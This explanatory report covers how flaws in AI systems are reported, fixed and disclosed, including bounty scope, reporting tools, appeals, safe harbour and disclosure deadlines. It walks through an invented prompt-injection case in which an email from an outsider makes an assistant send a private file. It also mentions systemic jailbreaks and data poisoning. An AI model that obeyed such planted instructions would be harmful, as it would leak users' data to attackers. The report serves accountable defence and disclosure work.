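# Vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and public postmortems for AI systems: what makes remediation accountable

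## How flaws in AI systems are reported, fixed and made public

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a computer system about a weakness in it and, eventually, telling the public. The practice developed around ordinary software, and companies that sell AI systems have since adopted it, along with bug bounties and postmortems. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. A postmortem is a written account, after a failure, of what happened, why, and what will change. Adoption has been uneven, and 36% of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) had no channel for reports.

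After someone reports a flaw in an AI system, the company has to read the report, believe it, change the product and test whether the change worked. The person who reported the flaw usually sees none of this. Remediation is accountable when someone outside the company can check when the company fixed the flaw, what it changed, how it tested the fix and how it followed up. A company can fix a flaw well without meeting this standard, but outsiders then have to take its word for it.

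### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats flaws as the broadest category, since a flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it withholds dangerous medical advice in English but gives it in Welsh.

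A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to read what they should not (harming confidentiality), alter what they should not (integrity) or put the system out of use (availability). For example, a shop's customer-service bot has a vulnerability if a customer can get another customer's address by phrasing the request cleverly. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. Once a stranger has obtained an address from the bot, there has been an incident, and repairing the bot is no longer enough.

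Prompt injection is a common attack in which someone plants text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows that text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, because the victim's own assistant reads the text.

In a jailbreak, a user deliberately writes input that makes a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse.

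How a company handles a report depends partly on whether it describes a prompt injection or a jailbreak. An injection that makes an assistant send out private files harms confidentiality. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text may not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties in the definition of a vulnerability. Companies often exclude such content problems from their bounties and take the reports through a separate channel.

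### The parties and the path of a report

The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The deployer, such as a hospital that has built a vendor's model into its booking system, runs the product and must install any fix. The user may never hear of the flaw. Sometimes a coordinator brings the parties together and keeps them talking. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which dates from November 1988, just after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. One organisation can hold several of these roles. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the example of a cloud provider that is both vendor and deployer. Most companies that sell access to an AI model also hold both roles.

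A report passes through receipt, triage, fixing, testing, notice and review. At receipt, the company acknowledges the report and, ideally, gets what it needs to reproduce the problem. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that this means the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another firm's product) and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. In triage, the company decides whether the report is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it. Engineers then make a change and test it. At this stage, CERT/CC gives the reporter the role of confirming the fix, and this is the only point in the standard process when an outsider checks the repair itself.

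Notice means telling the people affected, or everyone, about the flaw. Review means asking afterwards what went wrong, both in the product and in the handling of the report. CERT/CC wants the lessons to reach developers as well as the people who handle reports. A review is easy to skip because nobody outside the organization is waiting for it.

CERT/CC reduces vulnerability disclosure to two questions that each participant keeps asking: "What actions should I take in response to this knowledge?" and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody", so a patch alone does not complete it.

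### Public records, and where the software runs

When ordinary software has a vulnerability, the vendor normally publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes what was vulnerable, which versions were affected and what users should do. The vulnerability also gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) that has existed since 1999. The identifier lets a hospital's technicians, a journalist and the vendor confirm that they are discussing the same vulnerability. Authorised bodies, very often the vendors themselves, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name at least one affected product and recommend that it name the fixed versions. The identifier refers to the vulnerability rather than the fix, so it alone is no evidence that the vulnerability has been fixed.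 The rules also forbid assigners from refusing an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service or an AI system.

Advisories became normal partly because vendors needed them. Distributed software runs on customers' own machines, so a fix has no effect until customers install it. The vendor therefore has to tell them about the fix, and in doing so admits that there was a flaw. Outsiders can also compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

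A hosted system runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change it overnight without users doing anything. This is safer in the short run because nobody stays exposed by forgetting to update, but it also means the vendor has no practical need to tell users about the flaw. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted services often cannot see which version they are using. Once the vendor has changed the system, the person who found the flaw may be unable to reproduce it, and their screenshots may be the only evidence that it existed.

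Most consumer AI is hosted. Models whose weights anyone can download are distributed like traditional software, and copies already downloaded stay unchanged when the developer releases a fix. Many products combine installed software with a hosted model, such as a coding tool that runs on a programmer's laptop and sends every request to the vendor's servers. One report about such a tool may call for an advisory on the installed part, while the vendor changes the hosted part without announcing it.

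### How coordinated disclosure arose

Giving vendors a period of private warning before publishing a flaw is a compromise that people fought over for years. Locksmiths had the same dispute in the nineteenth century over whether to publish the weaknesses of locks. On the early internet, details of security holes tended to stay on experts' closed mailing lists. Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, let anyone post a vulnerability for anyone to read, a practice that became known as full disclosure.

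Rauch (1999) made the case for disclosing flaws publicly in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. Reporting a flaw only to the vendor, he argued, assumes that the honest finder discovered it first, when attackers have often had the same exploit for months or even years. Even when they have not, exploits tend to surface between the report and the patch. Users who know about a flaw can at least take precautions. Critics answered that overworked administrators could not keep up with a stream of published flaws, and that publication gives working attacks to people who could never have devised them.

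Rauch was not neutral, since he had helped found the company that ran Bugtraq, but he conceded the point about dangerous code. He replied that nobody can say how much damage the same hole would have done if it had stayed secret. That is true, but it supports neither side. His evidence was weaker than his argument. He cited a recently published hole in Microsoft's IIS web server that had left millions of machines exposed but led to few attacks. In 2001, the Code Red worm infected several hundred thousand machines through another published hole in IIS, weeks after Microsoft had issued a patch. This was roughly what the critics had said about administrators.

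The two camps were closer than they sounded. Bugtraq encouraged its contributors to warn the vendor before posting, and in 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy turned that practice into a written procedure, the RFPolicy. Under its terms, as described in CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, the researcher first contacts the vendor privately and allows time for a fix or workaround, and is then free to publish everything. People could not agree on how much time to allow.

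Vendors took to calling private reporting "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published was irresponsible. Bambenek (2010), in *Responsible Disclosure or Full Disclosure?*, found that almost all vendors favoured the practice, but said he detested the term. Microsoft, where the phrase originated, later asked people to say "coordinated" instead. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and agreeing when it becomes public. Publication is a required part of the process, and CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* lists the public among the parties who are to learn of the vulnerability and its remedy. To keep vendors from delaying publication indefinitely, many finders set a disclosure deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists.

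### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Vulnerability disclosure practices took shape around programs that do the same thing each time they run. AI models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce a leak on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Longpre and colleagues observe that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, which makes it hard to say whether a given model "has" the flaw. If an attack works one time in twenty, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. For this reason, Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports about a model's output state how often the bad output appears.

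Programmers may also be unable to locate the cause of a flaw in an AI system. A conventional bug is usually in particular lines of code, and changing those lines removes it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and none of them is a written instruction such as "obey strangers' emails". Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* lists attacks that work through what a system has learned, such as poisoning its training data, alongside attacks that exploit traditional software flaws. To address a learned flaw, a company can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but neither removes the flaw as conclusively as correcting a line of code.

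People disagree about whether machine-learning flaws need a separate disclosure process. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that they do in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Others see nothing special about a flaw if its effect is one that security teams already recognise, such as letting an attacker run code on the company's servers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* leaves the question open. The second view works well for an assistant that leaks files, because the leak is a familiar kind of harm and ordinary code decides what the assistant may access, but it is much less useful for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Welsh.

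One flaw may affect several companies' models. Software companies face a similar problem with shared components, but they have common code to repair. Separately built models can fail in the same way without sharing any such code. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes eight AI services that could be jailbroken with nearly identical input. CERT/CC notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X only on 8 April, and published on 25 April. Most vendors therefore had 50 days' warning, while X had 17.

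Little has been published about what the affected vendors did. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but its own vendor list includes only one statement. It is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X is listed as "unknown". Some of them may well have fixed the problem within days, but readers can't tell which ones from the notice.

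A company that publishes a flaw after fixing its own model may expose other companies' models with the same flaw, so sharing reports between companies would help. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, which leaves the person who finds a flaw to warn each company. Longpre and Appel propose a central body to route reports to everyone affected, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that each developer could subscribe to a tag with its model's name and receive all reports filed under it.

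### Six questions to ask of any fix

An outsider who wants to know whether a company has dealt with a flaw accountably can ask:

1. When did the finder report the flaw?
2. What did the company decide?
3. What did it change?
4. How did it test the change?
5. Whom did it tell?
6. What follows if it does not keep a promise?

In an invented example, a company sells a hosted email assistant that reads the user's inbox, drafts and sends replies, and can attach files from the user's storage. A researcher sets up two accounts of her own and finds that a message from one can make the assistant in the other reply with a private file attached, which is a form of prompt injection. The attack works in 6 of her 40 attempts, and she reports it on 3 March with a record of all 40.

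She receives an automatic acknowledgement the same day. On 14 March an employee writes to her that the company accepts the report as a serious vulnerability. Both dates exist only in her mailbox, so if the company later said it had acted within a day of hearing about the problem, no customer could contradict it.

On 20 March the company tells her that it has "deployed a mitigation", which is a filter that catches messages resembling hers. This is a point fix, meaning it stops the reported example. A class fix removes the cause shared by a family of examples. Here it might be a rule in the ordinary code that no file goes to an outside address until the user approves it. The company promises her such an approval step by 30 June. She cannot see the filter, and either repair would look the same to her because her message would fail in both cases.

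The company tested her message 20 times and saw no leak. If the assistant still leaked at her original rate of 15%, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no leaks in 20 runs, so this is fair evidence that her message has stopped working. But it is no evidence about reworded versions of the message, which an attacker would try next.

The company told only the researcher, and users did not need to install a fix. But someone else may have found the flaw before her, and only the company could check its logs to see whether a file had already been taken from a customer's account. If one had, that was an incident, and the customer still does not know about it.

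In July, the assistant still attaches files without asking on the test account of the woman who reported the flaw. She can publish if the terms she accepted when she submitted the report allow it. Without an advisory, no customer knows that the company promised an approval step, and the company loses nothing by leaving the flaw unfixed through August as well.

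## Which flaws companies accept, and how reports reach them

The company accepted the report from the researcher with the two email accounts. If its disclosure policy had listed prompt injection as out of scope, it would not have owed her a decision, a fix or a date. Scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw on which a company agrees to receive reports, and it limits every later step. The company has no deadline for handling a report outside the scope. Such a report also usually leaves no public record, because companies don't write advisories about things they don't count as vulnerabilities, and the same company often decides whether to assign a CVE identifier. The researcher could still publish on her own, but customers would have no way to look up how many such reports the company had turned away.

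Companies need some limit on which flaws they accept reports about. Users complain to AI companies about wrong answers all the time, and an engineer who reads every complaint has less time to fix a flaw that leaks someone's inbox. But each company sets its own limit, so it can exclude the flaws it would find hardest to fix.

### What 264 vendors accept

Yangheran Piao, Daniel Woods and Jingjie Li studied these limits in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took their 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy in the file where websites name a security contact, on the large bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 policies, some of them just an email address and a few lines of text. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws. For those 48, they also collected archived versions up to August 2025 to see when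 the rules had changed.

Of the vendors, 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, 36% had no channel, and the rest gave only a contact address. Forty-eight vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI. Model builders did better than average, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Among sellers of data-science platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

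The policies that mention AI treat some kinds of flaw very differently from others. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts of how often policies placed each kind in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
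| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small and it could change if two or three companies changed their minds about jailbreaks. Vendors accept a flaw when it breaks a security rule they already had, such as who may read which file. They also almost always accept model extraction, and Google's stated reason is that its models contain sensitive intellectual property. Self-interest can't fully explain these choices, since stolen data hurts customers as well as vendors. But the flaws vendors exclude most often are those that harm users or third parties rather than the vendor.

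How a finder describes a flaw may therefore decide what happens to it. The email assistant that sends out a private file has a prompt injection flaw, which four policies exclude, but it also gives an outsider unauthorized access to data, which none of the four exclude. Microsoft's bounty, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, made the same distinction, excluding prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. A finder does better to begin a report with the leaked file than with the prompt injection.

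Written policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as "silent" because their policies never mention AI flaws. One of them was Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a programmer's machine. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform's form offered AI categories but the vendor's rules left open whether such reports counted, so a finder would learn the answer only after doing the work.

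Another 46 vendors had clarified their position on AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explained what they wanted and often supplied examples or testing guides. Twenty-nine listed products or flaw types with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed AI problems to a separate form or address and paid nothing for them. Seven vendors outside this group refused AI reports. One of them, Tripadvisor, excluded its AI product in December 2018, the earliest AI-related change in the archived policies.

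Companies also change what their policies cover. The archives contained 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors, and more than half concerned which products or flaws were eligible. A flaw that is ineligible in March may be eligible in June, or the reverse. These changes are among the few steps an outsider can check without the company's help, because old versions of a public page often survive. A finder should save a copy of the policy on the day she reports.

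### Whether the reasons for exclusion hold

Some vendors explain their exclusions, and Piao and colleagues counted the reasons. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, five could not reproduce such problems reliably, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch the flaw.

Companies can reasonably reject many reports of single errors as "expected behaviour". Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone knows that it will sometimes miss a message, so a report of one missed message is of little use. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter would be more useful. Rejecting a report as expected behaviour is justified only if the company published what it expected before the report arrived, because otherwise it could call almost any failure expected.

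The argument from impact is strongest for jailbreaks. Google excludes them partly because it says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing at him, but not when he makes a fake intimate image of a classmate, who may never have opened the product. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the roughly 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, and misinformation another 15%. The incident database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so these shares probably overstate harms that make news. Even so, only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

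A company may answer that content problems belong with its safety team rather than its security team. That is reasonable if the safety team reads and answers the reports. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does, and Piao and colleagues leave the question of which department receives the reports to later research.

Failure to reproduce is the weakest of the five reasons, at least as a general rule. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but AI models normally behave inconsistently. A company that demanded success every time would reject the email researcher's attack, which worked in 6 of 40 attempts, even though an attacker needs to succeed only once. Failure to reproduce is a valid reason to reject a single screenshot with no record of the other attempts, but a company can ask for that record instead of putting the whole category out of scope.

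OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's content are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. This may well be true, and it is a fair reason to keep such reports out of a system built for paying finders and closing tickets. A company should still record them, because users have a greater need to know about a flaw if nobody can remove it. Anthropic was more hopeful about the same problem and expanded its bounty to cover jailbreaks, expecting safeguards to improve with attention.

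GitHub accepts some low risks to keep its product usable. That is defensible as long as someone reviews the decision when the product changes. Tricking a chatbot may be harmless when it can only talk, but may cause harm once the same model can access a calendar and send email.

### Finding the right form

Someone who finds an in-scope flaw still has to work out where to report it. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and public databases. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the non-profit MITRE, had 53. Three systems allowed anonymous reports and nine offered some route to publication. Eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations, though the survey did not measure how often they used it.

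A long form discourages finders, but shortening it leaves out details that engineers need. Even long forms can omit something important. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has already published or is about to, because this determines how urgent the report is, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this information.

The finder may not know which company to approach. The email assistant may run on another company's model, and the flaw could lie in the model, in the assistant or in the connection between them. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of such applications either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use. Only 17% of vendors other than model providers have disclosure rules that address AI, so the company the user can see is often less prepared to handle the report than the model's developer.

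The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed that finders use one standard flaw report, and that companies accept anonymous reports and keep talking to the finder while they work on a fix. Its 34 authors came from universities, AI companies, bounty platforms and other organisations. They also proposed a central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to route reports, decide how long a sensitive flaw stays private, and handle companies' requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) described it as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. Companies would therefore not control the list of flaws or the dates for disclosing them.

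FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, turns part of this plan into working software. The email researcher would use it roughly as follows:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers are no, yes and no, so the system treats her report as a vulnerability report.
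2. She identifies the product and describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and she can fill in up to 30 if she has more to tell. The form shows her the company's policies that the flaw may violate.
3. The system produces a file that both people and software can read. She can download it and stop there.
4. If she wants the system to send it, she chooses the recipients. It suggests the developer of the product she named, along with coordinators and databases that handle flaws of that kind.

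If she includes CERT/CC, an organisation outside the company has a dated copy of her report and could challenge the company if it claimed to have heard about the flaw two weeks later than it did. This may be the design's most useful effect on accountability, although its creators emphasise that it reduces duplicated work.

Delivering a report does not oblige anyone to act on it, however, and the company still decides whether the flaw is in scope. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of reports by default. This protects finders and gives attackers less to steal, but the system therefore produces no public count of reports sent and ignored. Reporting an unfixed flaw to more organisations also increases the number of people who could leak it.

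Evidence of adoption is thin so far. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tested early versions by filing real flaws they had already found. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. The 2026 paper gives no figures for reports sent, answered or fixed, and leaves the effect on reporting and triage for later study. Stanford HAI reported in April 2025 that the team was discussing a pilot of the center with partners. FLARE-AI routes reports, as the center was meant to, but does not set disclosure periods or rule on extensions. HackerOne, which runs one of the large bounty platforms, co-wrote and endorsed the 2025 proposal, but this does not show that its customers have changed their rules.

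### Appealing against a rejection

If a vendor rejects a report, the finder can publish it under ordinary disclosure rules and hope others agree. Cattell and colleagues consider this inadequate for AI, because readers often can't tell a real flaw from a misleading selection of bad outputs. If someone runs 1,000 prompts and publishes only the 20 failures, a model that fails 2% of the time looks as if it always fails. The vendor may have the data that would settle the matter but be unwilling to release it.

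The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal begins with the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it falls short. The vendor would write one for the whole system, including any filters around the model. In it, the vendor would state the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, and list known problems that it could not or did not intend to fix within the next year. The proposal gives the example of a malware detector whose vendor promises that it will flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand.

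A finder then submits example inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the card covers the problem. It may reject the report, or ask for more data if the sample looks biased. After a rejection, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data without sharing it with her. If the panel agrees with her, it recognises the flaw and the vendor is supposed to start work on it.

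The weakness here is that the panel judges a vendor by a standard the vendor wrote. A vendor with a vague card makes few promises that anyone can show it has broken. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the card for one of Mistral's models was too sparse for a process like theirs. They propose a "common use" rule, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor hadn't planned for it. They don't specify how many people are enough. They also leave implementation to the vendors, so it is unclear what would happen to a vendor that lost an appeal and did nothing.

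In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a co-author of the proposal explained that the paper had not discussed the drawbacks, mostly because the process was untested. A partial test came in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately written a model card with claims that OLMo could not meet. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

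Reviewers sent most submissions back at the first stage. The most common fault was that a participant had shown one successful attack of a familiar kind, when the reviewers wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. Several participants learned to supply that evidence after talking to the reviewers, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without those conversations. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. A vendor worried about irreproducible reports could keep the same kind of record.

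Two of the discoveries show why the breadth of a company's scope matters. One participant noticed that the card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model gave such advice readily and sometimes invented its content. The organisers changed the card to rule out legal use. This remedy is unusually visible because anyone can compare the two versions, but it changed only the instructions to users, not the model. The reviewers also discovered, only while working through the reports, that they had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Participants could not see this setting.

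Staff from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, its partner on OLMo's safety, judged the reports at the event, so the independent panel was not tested. Volunteers helped participants make their case. Longpre and colleagues later referred to an independent panel, but McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the team that did the judging, call it a vendor panel. There is no public sign that any commercial AI developer has agreed to be bound by a panel of outsiders. Finders who use a bounty platform have weaker recourse. Bugcrowd hears appeals and HackerOne offers mediation, but vendors are the platforms' paying customers.

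### What safe harbour protects

Looking for flaws can break a company's rules. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and either ban, read broadly, could cover much ordinary testing. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that do not.

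Companies can write their own terms or adopt a standard text. HackerOne offers one statement for traditional security research and another, launched in January 2026, for research on AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The separate statement is useful because someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous advice may not be doing "security research" in the usual sense, so a promise limited to security research might not cover her.

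A researcher's protection from legal action depends largely on who decides whether she acted in good faith. OpenAI welcomes reports from hackers "acting in good faith" and sets out the detailed rules on its bounty page. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a firmer test: a company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules of engagement. This is better for the researcher, because she can read the rules beforehand and the company has to identify what she did wrong. But the company still writes the rules and is the first to judge whether she broke them, and she might get an independent ruling only if it sues her.

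Vague rules weaken the protection further. Piao and colleagues found that, in policies that did not mention AI, three quarters of the clauses on legal compliance named no particular law and typically told researchers to obey "all applicable laws". Some AI policies prohibit any action that could harm the company's language models, which, read literally, might forbid a successful test.

A company can also punish a researcher without suing her, by banning her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A promise not to sue doesn't prevent a ban, so the 2025 proposal would protect researchers against both. For a hosted system, a ban may matter more than a lawsuit, because a researcher without an account can't check whether the company fixed the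 flaw she reported.

Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. If the email assistant runs on another company's model and a third company's servers, the researcher may have to satisfy three sets of terms. She was prudent to use her own accounts, because if she had obtained a stranger's file, the stranger might have had a claim against her that the email company could not waive. A company also cannot bind prosecutors. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That policy does not bind other countries' prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and its definition of security may not cover research into an AI system's behaviour.

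Even with a company's permission, a researcher who shows that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping the evidence or attaching it to a report. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form. FLARE-AI starts with a question about such material and, if the finder answers yes, blocks the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

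## Disclosure deadlines and what happens when they expire

A company can accept a report, promise not to sue the finder and then take as long as it likes to fix the flaw. A disclosure deadline gives it a reason to hurry, because once the deadline passes, the finder can publish without the company's consent. If the company is late, both attackers and the company's customers learn about the flaw before it is fixed.

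Without a deadline, the company controls the timing and its users carry most of the risk. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), written by members of Google's security team, described the usual practice of the time, in which researchers reported privately and vendors would "typically address the vulnerability at some later date". Google later set up Project Zero to look for serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. Its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) recalled that many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team gave vendors a 90-day deadline instead.

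### Evidence that deadlines speed up repairs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to measure how publishing a flaw affected the time vendors took to patch it. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. A deadline relies on a slightly different effect, which is that vendors act earlier to avoid publication. But a vendor that hurries once a flaw is public presumably dislikes publication enough to hurry beforehand.

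Google Project Zero's own evidence concerns deadlines directly, but it is weaker. Project Zero reported that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It did not name either vendor or compare them with vendors that faced no deadline over the same period.

In February 2015, Google's Project Zero began allowing 14 days beyond its 90-day deadline to vendors that had a fix almost ready. From then until 29 July 2025, it counted 1,927 reports. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Google counts the extra days as compliance, which gives a rate of 96.9%, while vendors fixed 85% within the original 90 days. Apart from these 14-day allowances, Google extended its deadlines in only 10 cases over the team's history. One was Spectre and Meltdown,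 two flaws in processor chips, for which it allowed 216 days in all.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, mainly wanted to alert companies that build on the affected product. The announcements also give outsiders a record of when the vendor learned of the flaw. In the email assistant example, that date was recorded only in the researcher's mailbox.

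Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists these reports one by one. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had resolved 37 of them (80%) in time, though they may have closed a few of these without a fix. Three more took between 94 and 101 days, and six remained open. Five of the six concerned Google's own products (Android or Pixel phones), and three of those five were more than four months overdue.

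### Project Zero's new timetable

Until November 2026, under what Project Zero called its 90+30 rule, a vendor had 90 days to issue a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a vendor that patches on day 47, with the details published on day 77.

Project Zero replaced this rule on 13 November 2026 with a policy it calls "Full X", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes the details a fixed number of days after the report, whether or not the vendor has issued a fix, and has dropped the 14 extra days. The deadline is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028.

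In the invented email assistant example, the researcher reported the flaw on 3 March, and the company installed its filter on 20 March and promised a proper approval step by 30 June. Under the 90+30 rule, she and the company would first have to agree whether the filter was a fix. She would publish on 19 April if it was and on 1 June if it wasn't. Under the present policy she would publish on 1 June in either case, and with a 30-day limit on 2 April. All of these dates fall before the company's deadline for the approval step.

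Project Zero had found it increasingly hard to manage arguments with vendors over whether a bug was fixed. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes repeated exchanges over a single bug, especially in code that outsiders cannot obtain. The team was also finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year. It still plans to track fixes and to say when one is missing, but whether a bug is fixed no longer affects the disclosure date. This policy suits hosted AI systems well, since a finder can rarely tell whether the vendor has added a filter or made a deeper repair.

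Three exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting follow a separate Google policy, which has set a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already published the details or if the vendor asks it to. In rare cases, it may still give hardware makers more time. Severity does not affect the date, because in the team's view a more serious flaw does more damage but attackers are no more likely to find it.

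Project Zero has also had a rule that when a vendor declines to fix a flaw, it publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's response, because it then treats the report as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies that exclude jailbreaks from their policies. A company that says a jailbreak is not a vulnerability has weak grounds for asking the finder to keep it secret.

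### What AI companies ask of others and promise themselves

AI companies receive reports about their own products under an inbound policy, and they report flaws in other people's software, often found by their own models, under an outbound policy. The table compares the two largest examples. Anthropic's outbound terms in the table apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep a 90-day deadline.

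| Term | Anthropic, reports it sends | Anthropic, reports it receives | OpenAI, reports it sends | OpenAI, reports it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence | Within 3 business days | No time limit | Aims for 3 business days |
| Date for repair | None apart from the publication deadline | None ("promptly") | None | None ("in a timely manner") |
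| Publication | After 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or on release of a patch if sooner | After written notice from Anthropic | No fixed date, usually after the vendor consents | After OpenAI authorises it |
| Active exploitation | 7 days | No separate term | May publish without consent | No separate term |
| Extensions | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress, 7 under active exploitation | No deadline to extend | No deadline to extend | No deadline to extend |
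| Publication without the vendor's consent | Yes | Not under the policy | Yes, in listed cases | Not under the policy |

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before it publishes the full technical details. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is, so a maintainer gains 15 days by rating a flaw as medium rather than high. Project Zero's fixed date avoids this incentive.

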